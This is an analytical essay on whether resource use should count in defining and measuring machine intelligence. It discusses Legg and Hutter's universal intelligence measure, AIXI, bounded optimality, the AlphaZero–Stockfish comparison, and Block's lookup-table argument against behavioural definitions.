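# Should resource efficiency be part of how machine intelligence is defined and measured?

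## Intelligence, capability and the resources that produce it

Machine intelligence is the ability of computer programs and robots to do things that require intelligence in people and animals. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition, and they disagree about whether resources should count. Some define intelligence purely by results, so that a machine is intelligent to the extent that it reaches its goals in many kinds of situations, however much computing time, energy or data it uses. Others consider a machine more intelligent if it reaches the same goals with less. Still others think the word only makes sense for a system that is short of time and knowledge.

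Most definitions of intelligence do not mention resources. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Of the eighteen from AI researchers, four mention limited resources (those of Ray Kurzweil, Pei Wang, David Poole, and Allen Newell with Herbert Simon), and a fifth, by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, requires that the solution come "rapidly". The dictionary and encyclopedia definitions do not mention resources, unless one counts "learning quickly" in the Columbia Encyclopedia. Most of the collected definitions describe people, whose brains all use about the same power, so there was little reason to mention resources. Machines can use far more energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts the brain at about 20 watts and the electricity for training a large AI model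 in megawatt-hours. One megawatt-hour would power a brain for nearly six years.

### Two chess programs

Suppose two chess programs score evenly over a long match. The light program examines a thousand positions before each move, and the heavy program examines a billion. Is the light program more intelligent?

The usual vocabulary for such questions comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. The agent is whatever acts, here the chess program. The environment is everything the agent deals with, here the board, the opponent and the clock. The goal is to win, and the reward is a number that measures success, say 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the same scheme with a coin game. In each round the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps both coins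 if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads four times in five, guessing two heads wins 64% of rounds and guessing one head wins only 32%, so an agent that keeps a tally and changes its guess will overtake one that keeps guessing one head.

A policy is the complete rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what has happened so far. It is written π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h of earlier observations, rewards and actions. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and so is "guess one head until the tally suggests a bias".

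The policy doesn't specify how the agent arrives at its action. A program running on hardware computes it. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, write the relation as f = Agent(l, M), meaning that program l on machine M produces policy f. Two quite different programs can produce the same policy. One program can also produce different policies on different machines, because a slow machine may still be computing when the agent has to act. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game will find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and so lose on time under tournament rules.

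Now suppose that the light and heavy programs choose the same move in every position, and that the heavy one runs on a machine fast enough to answer just as quickly. No opponent could tell them apart, because they share a policy and differ only in their programs and machines. In this report, capability means what a system can achieve under stated conditions, regardless of the resources it uses. A resource is anything the system uses up or occupies in producing the result. The two programs have equal capability but use very different amounts of resources.

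The example exaggerates a real case. In 2017 the company DeepMind tested AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing itself, against Stockfish, a conventional champion engine. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none, at one minute a move. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, or about 4.8 million and 4.2 billion over a full minute.

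AlphaZero examined almost nine hundred times fewer positions than Stockfish, but by one estimate it used several times as much hardware. It ran a deep neural network on each position, whereas Stockfish mostly added up weighted features that people had designed. AlphaZero also played on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while Stockfish had 64 processor threads. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) uses a rough conversion in which even a first-generation TPU is worth 60 ordinary processors. By that conversion, AlphaZero had the equivalent of at least 240 processors, nearly four times as many as Stockfish, though the comparison is loose because a thread is not quite a processor.

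Anyone who includes resources in the definition of intelligence has to specify which ones. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list eight kinds: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human effort, computation, network facilities and time. Memory, energy and money should be counted too. So should actions, since an agent may have only a limited number in which to learn how an unfamiliar environment works. These resources overlap, and one can often substitute for another. A set of labelled examples, for instance, is data, but it also took human effort to label.

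### Costs of building and costs of running

The match conditions leave out most of the resources used to build AlphaZero. Before the match, DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games and 64 newer ones to train the network on them. The finished program needed four TPUs to play. Stockfish drew on a different resource, the decades of work human experts had put into refining engines of its kind.

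*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, distinguishes training, in which a system learns patterns from data, from inference, in which the trained system performs tasks. Training compute is comparatively easy to estimate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, gives it as C ≈ κND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the number of tokens (the small units into which the training data are divided) and κ is a constant. Inference compute depends on whether the system produces one answer to a query or generates many, searches among partial solutions and checks the results.

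Developers can shift computation between training and use. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On the nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training computation let him cut the computation used during play about fifteenfold with no loss of strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

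Jones had expected improving performance to take much less computation during play than during training. His explanation is that a search during play only has to deal with the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position that might arise.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess network of 270 million parameters that chooses moves with no explicit search. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs, so the conditions stated with a capability figure matter. The search was done before the first game by Stockfish, which produced the 15.3 billion evaluations used to train the network. At 50 milliseconds each, these would have taken one machine about 8,864 days to compute in sequence.

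Martínez-Plumed and colleagues combine both phases by adding a one-off system cost to an application cost for each use. As the number of uses grows, the average cost per use falls towards the application cost. Suppose the light program takes ten billion units to build and one unit per game, while the heavy program takes almost nothing to build and a million units per game. The heavy program uses fewer units in total for roughly the first 10,000 games, and more after that. Which program is more efficient therefore depends on the number of games.

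### Definition, test and use

Discussions of machine intelligence often conflate three questions: what intelligence is, how to test for it, and what makes a system useful or dangerous. Resources can matter to any one of these questions without mattering to the others.

A definition of intelligence fixes what the word means, while a test yields evidence about the thing defined. Most researchers keep the two separate, but the psychologist Edwin Boring merged them in 1923 when he defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Psychologists call a sound link between definition and test "construct validity". *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes this as connecting a hidden ability, such as reasoning, with a concrete measurement.

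In AI, the link between a test and the ability it is meant to measure is often weak. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models, which found that more than half used a contested definition of what they tested or had no definition. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests measured different abilities, rankings should agree more closely within each group of tests than across groups, but often they did not.

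A test can limit resources even if the definition of intelligence behind it ignores them, because no examiner can wait forever. When AlphaZero played Stockfish, DeepMind gave each program one minute per move, and someone who thinks time is irrelevant to intelligence could have set the same limit. The margin between the programs still depends on that limit, because AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

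Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, points out in his slides *AI as Normal Technology* that evaluations of a model do not show whether products are useful, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* places both benefits and risks at the point where people deploy a system. Cost matters at that point, because the value of a system to a buyer is roughly the benefit of its performance minus the cost of everything it consumes. A large company may welcome a small gain at a price that a start-up cannot afford. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that resource use also affects danger, since a powerful capability that needs few resources comes within reach of malicious users. One can accept all of this and still deny that resource use has any bearing on intelligence, just as a cheap poison may be more dangerous than an expensive one without being more toxic.

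There may be no single correct definition of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that an exact replacement for a vague everyday word can be more or less satisfactory, but never strictly right or wrong. Carnap judged such replacements by their similarity to the old usage, exactness, simplicity, and fruitfulness, meaning how many general laws the new concept helps to state. These standards can conflict. For example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales and seals, but zoologists excluded them because a narrower concept was more useful to their science. Ordinary usage is therefore evidence about what intelligence should mean, but a definition that departs from it can still be better.

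### Four answers

The simplest answer is that resources do not count. Legg and Hutter take this view, defining intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A goal-achievement definition like this one scores an agent only by how well it reaches goals across environments, so the light and heavy chess programs get the same credit for their chess.

Intelligence can instead be defined relative to the resources used. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, holds that if two agents have the same goal and the same information, the one that reaches the goal with fewer resources is more intelligent. In his example of fetching a ball from over a fence, the direct route is the intelligent choice because it takes the least energy, unless an angry neighbour is likely to make it take more energy in the end. Lawrence compares only agents that both succeed. A ratio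 definition, which divides what an agent achieves by the resources it used, also ranks agents whose results differ. If the resource is the number of positions examined, the light program scores a million times higher than the heavy one.

A third option is to judge performance within a fixed resource limit. Russell and Subramanian call a program bounded-optimal if it does as well as any program could on a given machine in a given environment. The two chess programs tie on a machine that can examine a billion positions per move, and the light one gets no credit for leaving most of the machine idle. If the machine can examine only a thousand, the light program still plays at full strength, but the heavy one runs out of time.

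Finally, a definition can require a system to work under scarcity to count as intelligent at all. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition, the match result is very little evidence of either program's intelligence, which depends on how the program behaves when it has less time or knowledge than the problem demands. A program that only carries out a fixed search with all the time it needs does not qualify, however well it plays.

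Some proposals include resource limits in the definition of intelligence, while others measure efficiency without redefining intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) defines intelligence as a "resource-bounded capacity" but measures capability and efficiency separately. It measures efficiency as the useful information a system gains per unit of energy dissipated while it learns. A trained system that has stopped learning therefore scores zero on efficiency, even if it is highly capable. *CPR-IE* (Jiang, 2026) proposes a formula that combines compression, prediction and resource use, but states that the formula is not a definition of intelligence. Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals could therefore use the formula without changing their definition.

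The choice affects how systems rank, as the chess programs show, and it affects forecasts. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues observe that the estimated probability of automating a task may change completely depending on whether the forecaster means automation at a reasonable cost or at any cost. The choice also matters for the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will pursue certain means, such as resources and survival, because they help with most goals. Whether more intelligent agents would seek more resources or manage with fewer depends in part on how intelligence is defined.

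## Intelligence as success at goals, with resources left out

The most fully worked-out definition of intelligence as success at goals is Legg and Hutter's formal measure, universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter compared ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and found the same few ideas in them. An intelligent individual deals with an environment where it can succeed or fail, so it must have some kind of goal. It also has to learn, because it doesn't fully know the environment in advance. Their formula expresses these ideas mathematically and does not include computing time, memory or energy.

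### The loop and the reward

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation o and a reward r, and the agent responds with an action a, producing a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…. The agent's policy is π, and the environment is μ, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.

Rewards let us set a goal without language. Nobody can explain to a dog which trick to do, but a trainer can give it a treat when it does the trick. Legg and Hutter use the same method for machines. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns reward, such as winning at chess or guessing the results of coin tosses. To set a new goal, an examiner only has to specify a new environment.

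An agent's success in one environment is its expected total reward, V, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. But which of two agents has the higher total can depend on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second has 36, and the second moves ahead only after 640 cycles. Which agent is better therefore depends on how much the distant future matters.

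A common remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then someone has to choose the rate, and any fixed rate makes sufficiently distant rewards almost worthless. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1:

V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Each environment then sets its own timetable of rewards, and the formula needs no separate discount.

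### Weighting the environments

The measure covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight. Equal weights can be useless even for a finite collection. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard considers finite environments that never return to an earlier state. If all such environments of the same size have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, because the past gives no information about the future.

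Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests also depend on this principle. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next number is 58.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a fixed reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of that length has no program much shorter than itself. An environment gets the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit in its shortest program halves its weight. A very complex environment can still be easy, since it may give full reward whatever the agent does.

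The score, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the sum over all these environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

As Hibbard notes, the weights add up to at most 1, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

### Three agents in two environments

Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with K = 2 and weight 1/4, and a complex one with K = 5 and weight 1/32. Agent A earns 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one. Agent B earns 0.4 in the simple environment and 1.0 in the complex one.

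A: 1/4 × 0.8 + 1/32 × 0.2 = 0.20625

B: 1/4 × 0.4 + 1/32 × 1.0 = 0.13125

B has the higher plain average, 0.7 against 0.5, but A gets the higher score because the simple environment counts eight times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly rate IBM's chess computer Deep Blue very low because it can only play chess, a complex environment with a small weight. They rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, since that learner can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

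Agent C chooses its actions with the same probabilities as A, but does a million times as much computation before each one. It earns the same rewards, so its score is also 0.20625. The scores are equal because the formula contains nothing about the agent except its policy π. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier and shorter account, Legg and Hutter (2006) write that how the agent arrives at its actions is "left completely open", so the agent could even be a person pushing buttons.

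Extra computation can still raise the score if it leads to better actions. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down in the next cycle for a larger one. Over two cycles, climbing earns more than five times as much as resting. An agent that looks only one cycle ahead rests, while one that looks two cycles ahead climbs and scores higher. The formula includes the extra reward from looking further ahead but not the extra computation it requires.

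### The agent with the highest score

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years before the measure, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible and gives each one the weight 2^(−K). As observations and rewards come in, it shifts weight towards the environments that made them likely. Before each action, it considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

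As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, an agent's score is its expected reward in the weighted mixture of all environments. AIXI maximises that quantity, so no agent can score higher. Suppose that in the two-environment example the total reward depends only on the first move. Going left earns 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one, and going right does the reverse. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in. Going left scores 0.25 and going right scores about 0.03, so AIXI goes left and gets nothing if it is in the complex environment.

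An agent can therefore make the intelligent choice and fail. In another example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Players who say yes get the note. After twelve rounds, any sensible player says yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in round thirteen. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the more intelligent answer because it was most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

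For the same reason, AIXI would not be the best agent for every job on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of our world would do better in it. Legg and Hutter are also unsure how well people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

No ordinary computer, however fast, can follow AIXI's policy exactly, because AIXI depends on K, and no program can compute K in general. Finding the shortest program for something would require knowing which of the shorter candidates eventually stop and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this. By contrast, a program that searches every line of chess to the end would eventually finish, though it would take impractically long.

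Programs can still get close to AIXI's score, as Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. A program could store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table, with k so large that the remaining rewards hardly matter. Such a table exists even though no general method can fill it in. Every program falls short of AIXI and some other program comes closer, so there is no best computable agent. The table grows enormously with k, but its size doesn't affect the score. Hutter also defined time-limited versions of AIXI, which are computable.

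Legg and Hutter define intelligence by a quantity that nobody can calculate, and they defend this by comparison with randomness. A sequence counts as random if it has no regularity, and no finite set of tests can establish that. If randomness meant passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter prefer to state the concept in its strongest form and then look for better tests.

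### The choice of reference machine

K also depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant number of bits, but each bit halves or doubles a weight, so the ranking of agents can change. Hibbard describes a machine that produces one chosen environment when given the one-bit program "1", and requires a long run of zeros before every other program. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have almost none. If the chosen environment is the complex one from the example, agent B ranks above agent A.

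Leike and Hutter show that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum. An AIXI built for one machine can also score close to the minimum when another machine sets the weights. They conclude that the measure is relative to the choice of machine. They consider their rigged machines unnatural but know of no satisfactory criterion for a natural one. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

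This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an absolute scale of intelligence. It doesn't affect the treatment of resources, though, because agents A and C tie on every reference machine.

### "Superfluous, or wrong"

Legg and Hutter deliberately left resources out. They quote the definitions by Poole, Newell and Simon, Kurzweil and Wang that mention limits, and argue that adding limits to the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong".

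Legg and Hutter believe that limited computation is an unavoidable part of reality. If they are right, every agent is limited and a definition does not need to say so. But if the limits are not fundamental and someone discovers a vastly more powerful model of computation, it would be odd, they think, to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They object on similar grounds to W. D. Smith's definition, which tests agents only on problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If a breakthrough let agents solve harder problems too, those agents would surely be more intelligent.

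The argument's claim that resource limits are "superfluous" works against a definition that merely mentions them, but it is weaker against one that compares how agents use their resources. All cars use energy, so defining a car as a vehicle with a limited supply of it adds nothing. But some cars use much less than others, so comparing their energy use is still informative. Kurzweil's definition makes this kind of comparison because it refers to using limited resources "optimally".

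Legg and Hutter's formal measure ignores how long an agent thinks, because the environment sends nothing until the agent has acted. An agent that thinks for a century before each action gets the same rewards as one that gives the same answers at once. Legg and Hutter call the turn-taking "not a serious restriction", and they could reply that any limits that matter will show up in an agent's results, as when a slow chess program loses on time or a slow driver crashes. The measure can account for time if each cycle lasts a millisecond and silence counts as an action called "wait". A slow program then waits through thousands of cycles while a fast one acts, so the two have different policies and may earn different rewards.

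With that convention, a separate clause about time might be unnecessary. But the convention has to be added, because the formula does not connect cycles with seconds of computing. The convention also covers only resource use that affects rewards. An environment could deduct reward for electricity use, for example, but most environments in the sum do not.

The "wrong" half of the dilemma works best against definitions that require scarcity. A machine with practically unlimited computation would face little scarcity, and it seems odd to call it unintelligent for that reason. A ratio definition need not do so. A more powerful model of computation would presumably do more with each step, so a ratio that counts steps could rank machines that use it above older ones. Bounded optimality does not exclude such machines either, since even a very powerful machine can run the best possible program for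 it. The dilemma also ignores the current situation, in which every agent has limits but some have far more resources than others.

Legg and Hutter do count running time elsewhere in their proposal. For a practical test, they suggest replacing K with a measure such as Levin's complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 5-bit environment program that runs for 1,024 steps then counts as 15 bits. They suggest this mainly to make the measure computable, but they also argue that people would not usually call a short algorithm simple if it took an enormous time to run. Running time therefore counts against the simplicity of an environment but not against the intelligence of an agent. They would presumably reply that people use the words "simple" and "intelligent" differently, but their evidence for how people use "intelligent" is a hypothetical example about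 a rat.

### The rat with human abilities

Suppose a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human. Legg and Hutter say we would not think it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was much smaller. They conclude that we do not normally judge intelligence relative to resources.

A rat's brain weighs about two grams and a human's about 1,300. If intelligence were ability divided by brain weight, a rat that performed exactly as well as a human at every task would be about 650 times as intelligent. Few people would accept that. The example also counts against Lawrence's way of comparing agents that reach the same goal, which would rank this rat above the human if brain tissue is the resource.

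One reply is that the example is about the whole animal. The rat can do what the human can, so it is natural to call them equally intelligent. Someone comparing how well their brains are organised would probably choose the rat's, because it does the same work with much less tissue. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the first judgement concerns the policy, and the second concerns the program, taking into account the machine it runs on. Both judgements can be correct. The example supports Legg and Hutter if "intelligence" refers to what the animal can do, but it doesn't show that the word must always refer to that.

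The judgment also depends on which resource differs. Suppose the rat had a human-sized brain but needed a year for each problem that a human solves in a minute. Many people would hesitate to call the two equally intelligent, even if the rat's answers were just as good. Some established definitions also include speed. A statement on intelligence signed by 52 experts, which Legg and Hutter quote, includes the ability to "learn quickly". The rat example therefore shows that people ignore brain size, but not that they ignore resources in general.

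### Learning speed and the efficiency of intelligence

Legg and Hutter accept that speed of learning matters. They point out that trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually solve a hard problem without much intelligence. They suggest that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt "as quickly as possible given the constraints imposed by the problem at hand". In one respect this is a resource requirement, because the measure rewards an agent for learning within few cycles.

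In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, and the available reward halves with every cycle. An agent that repeats the same action for ten cycles before it starts to alternate gets only about a thousandth of the possible reward. Trying out possibilities in the environment can therefore lose the agent most of its reward, while trying them out internally between two cycles loses none, even if it takes a million times as much computation. Legg and Hutter say that an agent that learns quickly in their sense could be called "data efficient". Universal intelligence leaves out computation, memory and energy, but it depends on how well an agent uses experience and, in environments where early rewards count for most, on how few actions it wastes.

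They still describe the "efficiency of intelligence", getting the most intelligence per unit of computation, as a key goal of AI. On this view, intelligence and efficiency are separate quantities, so agents A and C are equally intelligent even though A is a million times as efficient.

This separation has a logical advantage, because measuring intelligence per unit of computation requires a measure of intelligence that has not already been divided by computation. Someone who defines intelligence as the ratio can keep both quantities, calling the undivided measure "capability" or "performance" and the ratio "intelligence", so the disagreement is partly about which quantity deserves the name. Legg and Hutter give it to the undivided measure because they want to build powerful and flexible machines, and in practice they care about how well a machine works. They give the same answer to the philosopher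 Ned Block, who imagined a machine that converses by looking up stored replies.

### McCarthy's "computational part"

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Legg and Hutter list this among the definitions with clear connections to their own. But in McCarthy's definition, intelligence is only one part of the ability to achieve goals. The rest presumably includes strength, money and social position.

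Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, defended McCarthy's definition in a 2020 commentary that addressed what it means for a system to have a goal. According to the reading notes *sutton2020john*, he treats having a goal as partly a matter of how an observer looks at the system. Someone who lives with a thermostat can usefully think of it as trying to keep the room warm, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. Sutton therefore counts a system as having a goal when its outcomes are a better guide to understanding it than its mechanisms are. He had made the same argument in a 2016 essay, in which he took the idea of the observer's stance from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, according to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*.

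In a later interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton repeated McCarthy's definition and added that intelligence comes in degrees. He considers cats very intelligent. He also said that the modern way to formulate a goal is in terms of reward, and that someone with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". This brings his position close to universal intelligence.

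McCarthy's definition helps with an objection to the simpler idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. A person who receives ten billion dollars can achieve far more but, as *playing taboo with intelligence* points out, has not become more intelligent. For McCarthy, intelligence is only the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and the money doesn't increase that part.

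The formula for universal intelligence gives the same result for a different reason. Its agent is only a policy, and a bank balance is part of the environment because it affects what the agent's actions accomplish. The gift moves the person from an environment where they are poor to one where they are rich, and the score already includes both environments. The objection therefore applies to the informal sentence about achieving goals, but not to the formula.

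Neither McCarthy's phrase nor the formula distinguishes a good program from a large computer. Suppose the newly rich person builds a data centre and runs a mediocre planning program on it, which now searches far enough ahead to make excellent decisions. If the data centre counts as part of the agent, the agent's policy has improved and its universal intelligence has risen. The computational part of its ability has also grown, since the improvement came from computing, but the owner added only hardware. Sutton's point about goals doesn't settle whether this should count as greater intelligence. A preference for outcomes over mechanisms makes the question harder to ask, because telling a clever program from a fast machine requires looking at the mechanism.

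## Lookup tables and brute-force search as test cases

A machine's mechanism matters most when its behaviour is excellent but the mechanism is trivial. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes such a machine taking the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list them all and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. McDermott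 (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, adds that the table also has to store pauses. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge might notice if the machine did not. The machine's delays therefore don't show how much work it is doing.

Block's argument has two premises. The first is that the machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, not just what the judge actually types. The second is that the machine isn't intelligent. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance. If both premises are true, the ability to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether a system is intelligent also depends on how it produces its replies.

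Block supports the second premise with a chess story, which a colleague told him was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, then the second grandmaster's answer on the first board, and so on. He plays brilliantly on both boards, but the grandmasters are really playing each other.

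Block's argument doesn't depend on copying or on the table's size. He says the machine would be just as unintelligent if the table had arisen by cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its information processing would still be of the most elementary kind. He also imagines a universe in which the whole table fits inside a human head, and he still considers the machine unintelligent. But size is the most obvious difference between the machine and a person, and several people have tried to defend a behavioural definition of intelligence by adding a limit on resources.

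### The size of the table

Consider a conversation of 1,000 characters, using only the 26 letters and a space. Each character has 27 possibilities, so the number of different conversations is

27¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴³¹

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, there would be too few atoms to store every possible 56-character conversation, which is about ten words long.

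Most of these strings are gibberish, so the table could be much smaller. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit of information, which reduces the number of plausible conversations to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹. The machine also needs only one reply to each remark, so the table has to cover variations only in the judge's half of the conversation. If the judge types 500 of the characters, about 10¹⁵⁰ possibilities remain, which is still 10⁷⁰ for every atom in the observable universe.

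Block accepts a similar calculation. He assumes that an hour's test contains 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He points out that tricks could shrink the table, but concedes that they only postpone the problem. The number of possible conversations still grows exponentially with length, so doubling the length squares the number.

### Adding a limit on resources

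Newell and Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the "exponential explosion of search". At a conference in 1978, Dennett used this idea to object to an early version of Block's argument. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by means that avert that explosion, then Block's machine doesn't have it.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, counts an agent as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. He argues that a judge can check this without looking inside the machine.

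First, the judge tests a random sample of conversations. Suppose the machine replies sensibly in 75 out of 100. If it could handle only half of all possible conversations, the chance of this result would be at most about 1 in 500. For 750 out of 1,000, the chance would be at most about 1 in 10²⁷. The sampling matters because a quite small machine could store just the conversations that came up, but storing half of all possible conversations would require a large one.

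Second, the judge makes the conversations too long for any table. Shieber supposes that every cube of space with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres could hold one bit, and calculates that the universe could hold about 10¹⁸⁴ bits. He rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰, which is about 2⁶⁶⁴. If each character carries one bit of information, a table could not cover conversations longer than roughly 670 characters, or less than a minute of talk. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise only to about 4,000 characters.

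A table as big as the universe would also be too slow, because no signal can travel faster than light. Shieber (2014) takes this limit into account in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* and finds that no such machine could keep up a conversation for more than about 27 seconds. One with a radius of a mile, storing a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

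In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque uses arithmetic to explore what a machine that passes could be using if not a table. A person who cannot add sits in a room with a book and has to give the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers. One possible book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then the section given by the second, and so on until they reach the answer. This book would need 10²⁰⁰ answers. A book of ordinary size could instead list the 100 sums of two single digits and explain how to carry, but anyone who learned that book would have learned to add.

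The philosopher John Searle argued that someone could hold a conversation in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding any Chinese. Levesque replies that even the much simpler behaviour in the adding room requires the appropriate mental qualities. The example is convincing for addition, because we know what a short book of instructions for adding looks like. Nobody knows what all the short books for conversation would look like, so the argument extends from addition to Chinese only by analogy.

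Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses the lookup table to argue that a computer could pass the Turing test in principle. Even if the conversation could run to 10²⁰ bits, far more than any two people would exchange, the table would still be finite. Anyone who thinks that computers can never pass therefore has to argue that every successful program would need time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this.

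He draws the line at exponential growth because a gap like the one between n and 2n steps depends too much on the details of the technology, while the gap between polynomial and exponential growth does not. This limit can exclude Block's machine, but it doesn't rank ordinary programs by efficiency. The heavy chess program, for example, is worse than the light one only by a constant factor, which alone wouldn't disqualify it.

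Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, propose also requiring the machine to pass the test with a program of reasonable size, so that it has compressed its information about the world. The adding book achieves this compression by replacing 10²⁰⁰ answers with a hundred sums and a rule.

The requirement has to apply to the program as the machine stores it, not to its Kolmogorov complexity, which can be low even for a huge lookup table. If a short program can converse like Aunt Bertha, a slightly longer one can print the whole table by running the first program on every possible remark.

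### Replies to the argument and the repair

Block thinks that accepting the repair means conceding his main point, because a definition that limits storage or search refers to what happens inside the machine and so no longer defines intelligence by behaviour alone. He also thinks that "averting" the explosion is ambiguous. If it means postponing the explosion long enough, some version of his machine, helped by tricks, might count as intelligent. If it means avoiding exponential growth altogether, people might not count, since our brains may use methods that would explode on longer problems and work only because the problems we face are short.

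Shieber's calculations weaken the first half of this dilemma, at least for a pure table, which can't postpone the explosion for even a minute. They don't affect the second half.

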